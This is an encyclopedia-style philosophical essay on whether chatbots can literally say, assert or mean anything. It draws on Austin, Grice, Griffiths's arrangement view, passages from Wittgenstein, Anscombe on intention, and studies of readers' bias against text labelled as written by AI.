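# Can AI systems say anything? The view that saying is arranging words intelligibly, and its critics

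## What it can mean to say that a machine said something

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on language models, which are programs that engineers train on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer users. People say that a chatbot said the shop was open, told them to restart the router or got the date wrong, much as they would say it of a person. Philosophers disagree about whether such reports are literally true. Some hold that to say something is to put words in an intelligible order, and that machines now do this as people do. Others hold that saying requires something more, but disagree about what.

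Suppose a user asks for the capital of Spain, and a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, borrow this case from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, producing the answer. Seven claims about it run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A string of characters appeared on the screen.
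2. The string is a sentence of English.
3. The sentence has its ordinary meaning, and it is true.
4. The chatbot said that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
5. The chatbot asserted it, which means putting it forward as true and being open to challenge over it.
6. The chatbot meant it.
7. The chatbot believes it.

Nobody disputes that a string appeared. Stone and Stojnić defend the next two claims, but set aside the question of whether Claude itself means anything by the string, which they consider harder. Other philosophers accept less. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (LLM stands for large language model) cites Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. Leighton's own example is like this one, but uses Paris and France. Users plan trips around the answer and infer from it that Paris is in France, and the model changes its output when someone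 corrects it. Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about whether the model has said anything.

### Clocks, signs, parrots and sleepers

People applied the verb "say" to things without minds long before chatbots existed. The handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* points out that ordinary English allows sentences, signs and even clocks to say things. A clock can say that it is ten past four without producing a sentence of English, so this use of "say" does not require one. The clock can be wrong, and someone who misses a train because of it has reason to complain, but nobody thinks the clock believes that it is ten past four. If "the chatbot said that Madrid is the capital" means no more than this, it is true and hardly worth disputing.

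A departures sign at a railway station can display the sentence "The next London train departs at 4 pm." The sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true or false, even though software assembled it from operating data and possibly no human being ever had it in mind. Stone and Stojnić give the conventional explanation that engineers designed the software so that its sentences would faithfully render the data, and this design gives the sentences their meaning. A passenger who reads a false time blames the railway company, not the sign. Replacing the sign with a person changes less than one might expect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the example of an employee who reads the same sentence over the loudspeaker because the job requires it and does not care whether any passenger believes it.

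Form letters also raise a puzzle about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. In a bank's letter, "you" refers to the customer who opens the envelope, even though the people who designed the letter had never heard of that customer. Stone and Stojnić note that the puzzle is not special to machines, since a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you" also addresses strangers.

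Suppose a parrot has picked up "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from its owner. A visitor would recognise the sentence and might quote it to others, but few visitors would report that the parrot had informed them about Spain. A woman who mumbles the same words in her sleep, unlike the parrot, knows English and very probably believes that Madrid is the capital. Still, she has asserted nothing, and it would be odd to hold her to the claim when she wakes. Leighton describes a similar case in which a man who is awake blurts out "Fire!" because of a nervous tic. The audience may run for the exits as if he had meant to warn them, but he meant nothing by it.

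An item in the upper part of the list does not always include all those below it, since the sleeper believes something without asserting it and a liar does the reverse. The order of these items is also open to argument. According to *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, asserting something entails meaning it, though not believing it. If that is right, "meant" belongs below "asserted", and a chatbot that means nothing cannot assert anything either.

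### Austin on the act of saying

Much of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. According to his *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), saying something is doing several things at once. The speaker makes certain noises (the *phonetic* act) and utters words as words of a vocabulary, in a grammatical construction (the *phatic* act). Generally the speaker also uses those words with a more or less definite sense and reference (the *rhetic* act), which for Austin together amount to meaning.

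Austin illustrates the gap between noises and words with a monkey. If a monkey makes a noise indistinguishable from "go", it has performed a phonetic act but not a phatic one, because it has not uttered the noise as a word. Austin took this case to be obvious and offered no test for harder ones. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green suggests sensitivity to grammar as a test. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" (the dog barks) with no idea what it means, yet still treat it as a noun followed by a verb and agree that replacing the verb with another would also make a sentence. If dust happens to settle on the floor in the shape of the same letters, the process that put it there has no such sensitivity, so Green concludes that there are no words on the floor. Language models pass this test, in Green's view, because the evidence for their command of syntax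 is strong. Passing would distinguish them from the monkey, but it would not show that they understand any words.

Someone who reads a Latin sentence aloud without knowing Latin utters the words without meaning anything by them, and so performs a phatic act but not a rhetic act. Austin connected this difference with two ways of reporting speech. 'He said "The cat is on the mat"' reports the words, and "He said that the cat was on the mat" reports what he used them to say. Similarly, a user who quotes a chatbot's output, "Madrid is the capital of Spain", reports only the words. If the user reports instead that the chatbot said *that* Madrid is the capital, they also claim, perhaps without noticing, that it used those words to say something.

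Austin called the act of making noises that form words and carry meaning a *locutionary* act. The distinction that mattered most to him was between saying something and what a speaker does in saying it. If someone shouts "It is going to charge," it can be clear what they said, and about which bull, but unclear whether they were giving a warning or merely making a remark. Warning, asking, informing and promising are *illocutionary* acts, which most philosophers now call speech acts. Austin distinguished these from *perlocutionary* acts, which are effects that speakers bring about *by* saying something, such as convincing or alarming people. A rough test is whether a speaker can perform the act by naming it. Saying "I warn you that the ice is thin" gives a warning, but saying "I alarm you that the ice is thin" does not in itself alarm anyone.

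If a geography teacher had answered the question about Spain, the locutionary act would be saying that Madrid is the capital, the illocutionary act would be answering a question, and the perlocutionary act might be settling a bet. The chatbot's answer settles the bet too. In a talk that Pembroke College, Oxford, summarised in *'Artificial Speech Acts'*, the priest and research fellow Oliver Wright accepts that language models have perlocutionary effects, because people read their words in a human setting. But he denies that the models perform speech acts in the basic sense, because they have no social context of their own.

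Some of the disagreement about whether chatbots say things is about what "say" means. Austin's locutionary sense allows a person to say something without meaning it, as a reciter or a translator does. Paul Grice, the British philosopher whose account of meaning underlies much of this debate, used "say" more strictly, so that nobody says anything without meaning it and a reciter only "makes as if to say" it. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* favors Austin's usage, on the ground that there is a perfectly good sense in which people say things they do not mean. Green's version of the locutionary act is stricter than Austin's wording in another way, since it requires the speaker to know what the sentence means. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened inside the chatbot and everything the user did with its answer, and still disagree about whether the chatbot said something.

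### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

The word "meaning" also has two senses here. *Sentence meaning* is what the words express in the language on the occasion of use, whatever the speaker had in mind. *Speaker meaning* is what a speaker means by uttering the words. When someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", the sentence meaning is a question about the hearer's abilities, but the speaker meaning is a request for the salt. Grice explained speaker meaning by the speaker's intention to affect a hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.

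A speaker can also accidentally say something other than what they mean. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at 6 pm. The doctor glances at his watch, points at the room and says that "she" should get it in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at 4 pm. A nurse who medicates Jane at 7 pm does what the doctor said, but not what he meant. The case also shows why the definition of sentence meaning mentions the occasion of use. The dictionary meanings of the doctor's words don't determine who "she" is or when the two hours began.

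Saying that the Madrid output has its ordinary meaning is a claim about sentence meaning, while saying that the chatbot meant it is a claim about speaker meaning. "Meant it" also has an everyday use, to do with sincerity, which is best kept apart from both. Someone who apologises for a broken vase but feels no regret has meant the words as an apology in Grice's sense, though the vase's owner may still complain that the speaker didn't mean it.

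### How a language model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 of them, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). In the first stage of training, the model receives trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and at each point has to predict the next one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the goal as maximizing the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where P is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token xₜ given the tokens before it. An automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to raise that sum. Engineers then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives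 a score for them. Some scores reflect which of several answers human raters prefer, and others reflect success at tasks such as solving a mathematical problem or using a software tool. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the basis of modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar process. They were first trained on web text, other datasets and text that other models had generated, and then received substantial further training to turn them into assistants, with paid workers choosing between outputs.

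When the user's question arrives, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Madrid is the capital of", nearly all the probability will fall on "Spain". The program picks one token, usually with some randomness among the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, until it reaches a token that marks the end. The agents of 2026, systems that carry out a task over many steps, use the same loop. Their actions also start as tokens, because some of the text the model produces is a command, for instance to search the web or run a piece of code. A surrounding program executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours.

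### Four positions

No one in this process plays the role of the engineer who designed the station sign to turn a timetable into sentences. Nobody at Anthropic decided that this sentence should answer this question, and, as Stone and Stojnić stress, a chatbot generally has no stock of data that its designers built it to put into words. The easy explanation of why the sign's words mean something therefore doesn't work for the chatbot's words, and philosophers have responded in four ways.

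In The Lamp's *Ghosts and Dolls*, the theologian Paul J. Griffiths draws the arrangement view from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this view, to speak or write is to put words in an order others can understand, regardless of what happens inside the speaker or writer. The intention view, which descends from Grice, holds that an output has meaning only if its producer has the right intentions. Other followers of Wittgenstein hold that words count as speech only within a shared way of life, among beings who use them while acting and responding to one another. A last group holds that to say something in the full sense is to make a commitment, so a speaker must be someone others can hold to what they said.

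## The view that saying is putting words in intelligible order

Griffiths's essay *Ghosts and Dolls* (The Lamp, Lent 2025) is about literary prejudice. Some readers who learn that a language model produced a story decide that it is worthless without reading it. Griffiths argues that they have no good reason to do this. His argument relies on an account of what writing is, which is the source of the arrangement view.

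He uses "writing" to mean composition, or "putting words in order so as to bring into being a legible verbal ensemble". This definition requires only that people can read the result, so people and language models both write in this sense. It leaves open whether any thought accompanies the act, whether the act has a meaning, and what kind of thing performs it.

An objector might say that a language model composes nothing, because it runs code that people wrote and starts when someone types a prompt, much as a puppet moves when someone pulls its strings. Griffiths answers that the people who build these systems can neither predict nor see clearly how they will respond to a request, which is not true of puppets. Human writers are also less independent than the objection supposes. They got their language from other people, write in response to events, and follow grammatical rules they did not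 make.

Griffiths defines writing, but the argument he builds on that definition also covers saying. He says several times that what holds for speech holds for writing, and most of his examples are of talk. If people usually talk without any inner accompaniment, and are still saying things, then the lack of an accompaniment cannot show that a chatbot has said nothing. The definition alone doesn't establish this. Someone who holds the intention view can agree that chatbots "write" in Griffiths's sense, since he has stipulated that the word implies nothing about meaning, and still deny that they say anything. Griffiths also needs the claim that human speech doesn't generally involve anything more than putting words in intelligible order.

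### The argument from fluency

People who deny that machines really write usually argue that machines do not think, intend or mean anything. Griffiths replies that much human talk is *fluent*, meaning that the words come without deliberation. Neighbours exchange the greetings that local manners require, tradespeople use the set phrases of their trade, and preachers, comedians and parents talk at length without pausing to choose their words. Writers, too, often write a sentence before they have thought about it. Deliberation would get in the way, since speakers who have to stop and think start to stammer. Griffiths gives no figures, but he judges that most human speech and writing is fluent in this sense.

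Most of what people say has no separate thought running alongside it. If real speech required one, most human talk would be only an imitation of speech, which is what critics say of a chatbot's output.

A defender of the test can weaken it to require only that speakers be able to answer "What did you mean by that?" afterwards. Griffiths agrees that they often can, and that working out the answer is a kind of thinking. But the question seems out of place when someone has just sung a song, recited a line of poetry, chanted something in a playground or called their husband "darling". At other times the speaker can find no other words for what they said. Even speakers who have a good answer will soon run out of answers if someone keeps asking, as a three-year-old might.

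Griffiths compares the view he is attacking to the belief that each speaker has a jewel inside, which only the speaker can see and whose light gives the words their meaning. Believers need the jewel to be present for every utterance, yet they have to admit that speakers hardly ever notice it. Griffiths prefers to say that it is present occasionally, and that what people mean is generally no different from what they say.

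Griffiths considers two ways to defend the view that real speech and writing require thought. The first looks for the thought in the speaker's past. A lecturer who can talk off the cuff about Pascal's account of grace presumably studied for years, and chose to. Griffiths thinks such cases are untypical, because people acquire most of their fluency without deciding to, and even the lecturer relied on conditions that were already in place, such as an established body of writing about grace. The second points to occasions when thought plainly does accompany writing. Griffiths describes a fluent writer of English composing a paragraph about hope in French. She replaces *espoir* with *espérance* throughout and can't tell whether the paragraph is now better or worse. She is certainly thinking about her words, but because she is stuck. If this kind of thinking were the mark of real writing, people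 would really write only when they were having trouble with it.

Griffiths compares the objection that machines cannot write because they are not alive to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading people's abilities from the shape of their skulls. Phrenologists, he says, would claim that people with certain skulls could not compose music, even when those people appeared to be composing it. He thinks it is the same mistake to hold that things with blood and brains can write and things made of silicon cannot, whatever they seem to be doing. He concludes that there is no reason to assume in advance that machine writing is tainted. It may well be trivial or crude, but readers can only find that out by reading it.

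### The passages from Wittgenstein

Griffiths takes his model from a remark about animals in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In §25, Wittgenstein considers the common idea that animals do not talk because they do not think. He replies that "they simply do not talk", or better, that apart from the most primitive forms they do not use language. He adds that giving orders, asking questions, telling stories and chatting belong to human natural history, as walking and eating do. Griffiths takes this to show that speech needs description more than explanation, and that nobody should assume a hidden process of thought behind it. This is a fair use of the passage, but if one can simply observe that animals do not talk, a critic can claim to observe the same of machines, and §25 contains no test for deciding between the critic and Griffiths. Some readers of Wittgenstein side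 with the critic, including Brandon Taylor, who quotes §241 on agreement in form of life in a letter to The Lamp. They could also cite §344, where Wittgenstein denies that a parrot talks to itself.

The three-year-old's questions end, in Griffiths's phrase, with one's spade being turned. The image comes from §217, where Wittgenstein asks what justifies someone in following a rule the way they do, for instance in continuing a series of numbers. When the justifications run out, "my spade is turned", and all that is left to say is "This is simply what I do." Wittgenstein was digging for reasons, whereas Griffiths imagines someone digging in the inner world for meanings. The difference matters because the reasons someone has already given still count when they have no more to give. A regular customer who asks for "the usual" can explain that she meant a black coffee, and that answer is correct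 even if she has nothing to offer when asked what she means by "coffee".

A passage that Griffiths does not cite gives better support. In §329 Wittgenstein says that when he thinks in language there are no "meanings" going through his mind in addition to the words, because "the language is itself the vehicle of thought". In §332 he asks the reader to say a sentence with understanding, and then to do only what accompanied it, without saying the sentence. Most people will find that there is nothing to do, which counts heavily against the view that meaning is something in the mind in addition to the words.

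But Griffiths goes on to say that most fluent speech is largely free of thought, which is not Wittgenstein's view. In §318 Wittgenstein assumes that people normally think while they talk, and says that the thought does not seem separate from the expression. In §341 he compares speech with and without thought to playing a piece of music with and without thought. A pianist who plays thoughtfully is not doing a second thing while she plays, yet her playing really does differ from that of someone running through the notes. J. C. Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* traces this way of thinking to a June 1930 entry in an early notebook, "Thinking is the use of symbols."

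The ghosts and dolls of Griffiths's title come from §§359–360, where Wittgenstein considers whether a machine could think or be in pain. He asks whether the human body should be called such a machine, since it comes as close as anything could. He then considers the objection that a machine surely cannot think, and answers that this is not an empirical statement. He says that people only say of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks, and that they also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. Griffiths adds machines to the list, citing his car's cruise control, which "decides" that the vehicle in front is too close.

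The passage does remove one argument against machines, since it implies that nobody found out that machines cannot think by examining them. Its mention of dolls helps the case for machines less. In §282 Wittgenstein says that children who say a doll is in pain are making a *secondary* use of the concept of pain, and he asks the reader to imagine people who pitied only dolls. That idea is odd, which suggests that pity for dolls depends on pity for people. If the same is true of thinking, then a doll thinks only within a game that children have modelled on human life, so Griffiths needs chatbots to be more like people than dolls are.

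### Unplanned speech and unintended speech

A shop assistant who says "Have a nice day" for the two-hundredth time that week doesn't plan to say it, and may be thinking about lunch. Griffiths is right that no conscious intention accompanies her words, but it doesn't follow that she says them unintentionally. The argument from fluency depends on assuming that it does.

G. E. M. Anscombe, who translated the *Investigations* into English, developed an account of intention that distinguishes them. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" refuses the question, but someone who answers "For no particular reason" does not, and so may have acted intentionally. The shop assistant would answer that she says it to everyone, while the woman who mumbles about Madrid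 in her sleep would answer that she had no idea she was talking. Their answers separate the two cases as most people would, whether or not a thought occurred alongside the words. Anscombe also argues directly that calling an action intentional does not mention any extra feature it had at the time. Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, describes her as holding that an intention is an aspect of the act, and adds that most philosophers have instead taken intentions to be prior events that cause actions.

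Anscombe's account even covers Griffiths's playground chant. If asked why she was chanting, a child might well say "no reason", and Anscombe counts that as an answer. But she holds that there would be no such thing as intentional action if nobody ever had any other answer to give. So it doesn't matter much that speakers often have little to say about what they meant, as long as they sometimes have something to say.

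Griffiths's list of cases where the question has no answer also mixes different kinds of case. Someone reciting a line of poetry or singing a song is repeating words that another person composed, and many philosophers would deny that a reciter says anything in the full sense. By contrast, someone who says "Good morning" may be unable to paraphrase it, but can tell you that it was a greeting and whom it was for.

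The intention view descends from Grice (1957), who in *Meaning* disclaims any wish to fill people's talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences" and says that explicitly formulated intentions are comparatively rare. When a speaker has not formulated an intention explicitly, hearers take the speaker to intend what people normally convey by those words, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. If the words leave doubt, the context usually settles it, so a man who calls for a pump at a fire is not taken to want a bicycle pump. Even a definite plan doesn't settle what someone intended on a given occasion. Grice imagines a man who plans to throw a letter in the dustbin and then takes it to the post. Grice therefore expected the fluent speech Griffiths describes, so it is no evidence against him.

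Wittgenstein makes a similar point in §§33–35, with the example of pointing to a sheet of paper. A person can point to its shape and then to its colour. They might trace the outline the first time and hide it with a hand the second, but they need not do either, and even something that happened every time would not be enough to make this pointing to the shape or the colour. That depends on the circumstances, including what came before and after. Wittgenstein does not conclude that nobody ever means the shape. In §337, he says that an intention is "embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions", so nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist.

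The argument from fluency works against someone who says that the chatbot has not spoken because no inner event accompanied its words, since that opponent has no good account of the shop assistant. But an opponent can avoid the argument by saying that she intended her greeting in the same ordinary way that she intended to hand over the change, and that the chatbot intended nothing. If intentions show in what people do and in the circumstances, this opponent has to say what is missing from the chatbot's behaviour or circumstances, and the answer could change as chatbots change.

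*Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality* takes on this burden. The paper rejects, on Wittgensteinian grounds, the idea that intention is an inner state, and asks what behaviour would justify describing a chatbot as having beliefs, desires and intentions. Standard GPT-4 failed at once, because it replied that it had no desires. A version set up to play a conscious AI wrote fluently about its longing to understand human emotion, but within a few questions it described these desires as a narrative device. The paper also points to the lack of a stable character from one conversation to the next. People who say one thing on Monday and act against it on Tuesday owe an explanation, but GPT-4 had no earlier conversation to be consistent with. These details have dated, and the paper treats them as limits of the technology that engineers might overcome. Its method still answers Griffiths's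 claim that critics who give up the inner accompaniment can exclude machines only by kind, as the phrenologists excluded people. The paper gives up the inner accompaniment and excludes GPT-4 because of how it behaved.

### The comparison with prejudice

The essay opens with women who wrote under men's names. The Brontë sisters and George Eliot did so largely because they and their publishers expected books by women to find fewer and more condescending readers. Griffiths calls the analogy with machine writing "formally exact". In each case, members of a group appear to write, and anyone can read the texts. People who reject those texts unread have to explain what about the group spoils them. Critics once said that women lacked the attention, imagination and knowledge of literature that good writing needs, but hardly anyone says so now, because of what women went on to write.

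But critics of the Brontës' time doubted whether women could write well, not whether a woman who wrote a sentence meant something by it. People do doubt this about language models. Good novels were the right evidence against the old prejudice because it concerned who could write them. An excellent story from a language model would show that the model can produce excellent stories, and the intention view could accept this unchanged. Griffiths does not rely only on the analogy, since he argues separately that the appeal to meaning fails. But if the argument from fluency succeeds, he hardly needs the analogy, and if the argument fails, the two cases differ in the respect that matters.

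The comparison also conflates whether a text is worth reading with whether anyone said anything in it. Passengers have good reason to read a departures board, whether or not it says anything in the full sense, and people say many things that are not worth hearing.

Some experimental evidence supports Griffiths's claim that prejudice against machine writing is widespread. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals 2025) asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) and versions of them generated by GPT-4. The passages were presented without labels, with correct labels, and with the labels swapped. Both the people and the models favoured whatever was labelled as human. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's work and preferred text labelled as human by about 26 percentage points. Swapping the labels doesn't change the passages, so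 this is prejudice in Griffiths's strict sense, a judgement that does not come from what the judge has read. The models showed more of it than the people did, which is an odd result for his analogy.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found less evidence of this prejudice. Their 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, presented as human-written, as AI-written or with no author line. The AI label did not consistently lower average ratings. Participants enjoyed a story more if they thought more effort had gone into it, even if they believed an AI had written it. Those with a more favourable view of AI were also more willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written. So the prejudice seems to depend on the texts and on the readers. Some effects of a label are also reasonable, because the author's identity is relevant to someone who admires a poem partly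 for the work that went into it.

Joshua Dill, a reader, raised a related point in The Lamp's *Correspondence*. With a day job, small children and an unread copy of Dante's *Purgatorio* by his bed, he sees no reason to apologise for leaving machine literature alone. He notes that people often choose books by kind of author, as when they read only female novelists for a year, and that they can pass over the Norse sagas without thinking the sagas are tainted. He wants to read Dante partly to encounter the person behind the text.

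Griffiths concedes nearly all of this in his reply. He agrees that life is short and that readers may choose what they read. He objects to the claim that writing by a category of writer, such as women, Catholics, white men or artificial intelligences, is not worth reading *because of* the nature of those writers. He says such positions are always phrenological. As a comparison, he says that he doesn't watch American football but has no theory on which it isn't a game.

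This makes his thesis easier to defend, but less relevant to whether chatbots say things. The reply also does not address Dill's remark about the person behind the text. A reader who wants to meet a person has a reason beyond taste to avoid machine writing, because the reason depends on what kind of thing produced the text. That does not seem phrenological. The football example is not quite parallel either. Only someone with a peculiar theory would deny that football is a game, whereas people with no theory disagree about whether chatbots say anything.

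### Whether order is enough

Some theorists reach a similar view without appealing to fluency. In *ChatGPT*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023) start from the French writers Roland Barthes and Jacques Derrida. Barthes held that a text comes together in its reader, and that the author's intention does not fix its meaning. Derrida, building on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, held that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs, much as a dictionary explains words only with other words. If they are right, a language model's output can make sense without a speaker, because the other texts it draws on are enough. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel treat authorship as something that people, language and technology share, rather than concluding that the model is an author, and at one point they propose dropping the notion altogether. Griffiths keeps the notion of a writer, and expects machines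 to have interesting styles of their own because they are trained on far more text than any person could read.

An account on which readers find the meaning in the text can explain how "Madrid is the capital of Spain" becomes intelligible on a screen, but it gives no reason to conclude that the chatbot said so. The chatbot must have done something to count as having said it, which is why Griffiths's definition requires an *act* of putting words in order.

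Griffiths does not explain what makes composition an act. If any process that leaves legible words will do, then waves that happen to leave a sentence in the sand have written it, and photocopiers write too. If "so as to" in his definition means that the writer must aim at a legible result, then composition requires an intention, and his view becomes a version of the intention view. The most promising reading falls between these and requires that the words come out in a certain order because of how they fit together as words. Waves and dust fail this condition, and photocopiers and parrots only repeat an order that someone else produced. A language model meets it because it computes each token from all the text before it, and Green's test of sensitivity to grammar supports the same conclusion. This reading also fits Griffiths's reply to the puppet objection, where he stresses that people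 and machines both follow grammatical rules and respond to earlier texts.

This view has some consequences that Griffiths would have to accept. A sleeper who mumbles a new sentence about Madrid has composed it, and so has said it. That is tolerable, because people do report what someone said in their sleep, though they would not hold her to it. A driver who says "left" when he means "right" has said "left", and most passengers would agree. But these speakers can have said *that* something is so only if words keep their ordinary meaning whoever arranges them, which Griffiths assumes without argument.

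Wittgenstein describes a case in §207 that casts doubt on this assumption. Explorers find a people who carry on ordinary human activities and seem to speak an articulate language. If someone gags one of them, their actions fall into confusion, so their actions depend on the sounds. But the explorers cannot learn the language, because they find no regular connection between the sounds and what the people do. Wittgenstein says that there is not enough regularity here to call it a language. A chatbot's English differs because English speakers connect those words with their actions every day. But the speakers make that connection, and no arrangement of the words could have supplied it.

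Order is not always necessary, either. In the miniature language of §2, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of this as a complete language, though nobody using it ever puts two words together. Griffiths could treat a single word as the limiting case of a composition, and he distrusts general theories of language too much to want his definition turned into one. But word order doesn't explain what makes the builder's shout a piece of language. The natural explanation is that the assistant has learned to fetch a slab when he hears it.

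## Followers of Wittgenstein who deny that chatbots speak

Many readers of Wittgenstein think that chatbots lack the very connection between words and deeds that the builders' language has. They agree with Griffiths that no inner accompaniment turns noises into speech. In their view, the life in which people use words does that, and a program trained on text has no part in it.

### What "use" includes

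In §43 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that for a large class of cases, though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". People shorten this to "meaning is use", which can seem to favour language models, because training teaches a model in great detail which words people put together. If use were only a matter of which words go together, a model would know the use of English words, and therefore their meaning.

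But Wittgenstein's examples of use involve much more than arranging words. In §1 someone gives a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" in a table of colour samples, then recites the numbers up to five and takes out a matching apple for each. Wittgenstein declines to say what "five" means and describes only how the shopkeeper uses it, which is to count out fruit. In §7 he calls language, together with the actions that go with it, a "language-game". In §6 he compares teaching a word by pointing to connecting a rod to a lever. Connecting them sets up a brake only if the rest of the mechanism is in place, and a lever on its own "may be anything, or nothing".

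Someone who uses a word can also get it wrong. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, uses the example of measuring to explain the agreement that Wittgenstein describes in §§241–242. Agreeing that a certain ruler is a metre long is useless unless people also lay it alongside things and read off lengths in the same way. Hacker thinks Wittgenstein means this agreement in what people do when he speaks of agreement in "form of life" rather than opinion. People must also mostly get the same results, or the practice of measuring would die out. A chatbot's outputs largely match those results because the text it learned from is full of them, but people did the measuring.

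Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that grand claims about language models wrongly assume that a natural language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. They hold that language is a way of acting. On that view, a larger collection of text is only a fuller record of what people did.

By itself, however, "form of life" is a weak test of whether something can speak. Hacker points out that the phrase occurs only three times in the *Investigations* and is not a technical term. Wittgenstein uses it in §23 to stress that speaking is part of an activity, and in §241 to say what kind of agreement a shared language rests on. He does not set conditions for counting as a speaker in either passage. Critics who want to deny that chatbots speak need to say which activities matter and why.

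### Chess moves, parrots and gramophones

In §200 Wittgenstein imagines two people from a tribe that has no games sitting at a chessboard and going through the moves of a game, even with all the thoughts that usually go with them. Anyone who knows chess would say that they were playing it. He then supposes that they yell and stamp their feet instead, in such a way that suitable rules would translate this into a game of chess, and asks what right anyone would have to call it playing a game. In §199 he has just said that playing chess, making a report and giving an order are customs or institutions, and the tribe has no custom of playing chess.

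A critic can put a language model in the tribe's place. Its outputs correspond to moves in a practice it doesn't belong to, and people who do belong see them as moves. This is a reasonable use of the passage, though Wittgenstein ends with a question and never denies that the pair are playing. Also, nobody around the pair knows chess, whereas English speakers respond to a chatbot's outputs all day. Chess computers are a further problem for the comparison, since hardly anyone hesitates to say that they play chess. The critic's best answer is that making a promise takes much more than producing the sentence, whereas playing chess takes little more than making legal moves and trying to win.

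Critics can also cite §281, where Wittgenstein says that only of a living human being, and of what resembles one, can people say that it has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. Speaking is not on his list, so critics have to add that only something of this kind can speak. Wittgenstein also glosses "resembles" as "behaves like", so the test is how a thing behaves, not what it is made of. Chatbots currently do poorly on this test because they only produce sentences, whereas a person in pain also winces and limps. A machine that could behave in more ways might do better.

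In §344, Wittgenstein asks whether there could be people who never spoke aloud but talked to themselves in their heads. He answers that we say someone talks to himself only if he can speak in the ordinary sense, and that we don't say it of a parrot or a gramophone. If he is right, the natural description of a reasoning model as talking to itself when it writes out its intermediate steps already assumes that the model can speak, so it can't help to show that the model does. His examples don't show that the model can't speak, either, since parrots and gramophones only repeat what someone else said.

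### Having something to say

Rush Rhees, a pupil of Wittgenstein who became one of his literary executors, thought that the builders of §2 were not speaking. In "Wittgenstein's Builders" (1960) he disputes the suggestion that their four calls could be the whole language of a tribe. If they use the words only on the job, and never ask about a misheard order, argue about where a pillar should go or mention slabs at home, Rhees thinks they are exchanging signals. When people can speak, what they say in one place bears on what they say elsewhere, and they understand a word in one setting partly through its use in others. So he finds conversation a better model of language than games, which may be unrelated to one another. Conversation also requires people who have something to say to each other.

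Hacker agrees that it is hard to imagine the builders' calls as a complete language, but thinks this doesn't matter to Wittgenstein's points. It does matter for chatbots, because their situation is nearly the reverse of the builders'. The builders act on their words but cannot discuss them, while a chatbot can move from talking about slabs of concrete to slabs of chocolate, explain the connection and joke about it, but doesn't fetch slabs. If Rhees is right, fetching slabs was never enough to make the builders speakers, and the chatbot has much of what they lacked. A critic can still deny that the chatbot has anything to say.

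Michael Franke argues for something like this in a playful blog post, *Wittgenstein says*. He asks what people would do if they shared the training goal of language models and talked only to make each next word predictable. Their best strategy would be to stay silent or repeat a single word forever, since that would be easiest to predict. So the goal provides no reason to inform, promise or greet, and a model does not greet anyone even when it outputs "hi!". Franke concedes that further training to be helpful would make silence a bad strategy, but he thinks this changes matters only a bit, because being a helpful assistant is just one of the many language-games that people play.

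He adds that it would be unfair to fail ChatGPT for being unable to hand over five apples. He looks for a test on the border between words and other actions, and chooses silence, because he thinks a system that speaks English should be able to say nothing when that is the right move. ChatGPT replied when he asked it to be silent.

The argument from training goals has a gap, because what shaped an ability need not be what anyone uses it for. Natural selection presumably favoured talkative apes because they left more descendants, but people don't say good morning to their neighbours in order to have children. The problem with the test of silence is that the ordinary chat interface requires a reply to every message. Agents send messages by issuing commands, so they can refrain. Franke could answer that sending nothing is not the same as keeping quiet, since a radio doesn't keep quiet when someone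 turns it off. A guest who says nothing about the burnt dinner is being tactful because she noticed it and could have mentioned it. An agent's silence would likewise count as keeping quiet if what it did before and afterwards showed that it had a reason to hold back.

Speakers also have to take responsibility for their words. In "Must We Mean What We Say?" (1958), Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher who drew on both Austin and Wittgenstein, gives the example of asking someone "Do you dress that way voluntarily?" The question implies that there is something peculiar about the person's clothes. Cavell holds that speakers are as responsible for what their words imply in the circumstances as for what they state outright, so it would be no defence to point out that the question mentions nothing peculiar. Learning these implications is part of learning the language. The "must" in his title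 therefore concerns what people commit themselves to by talking, and has little to do with an act of meaning that goes on while they talk.

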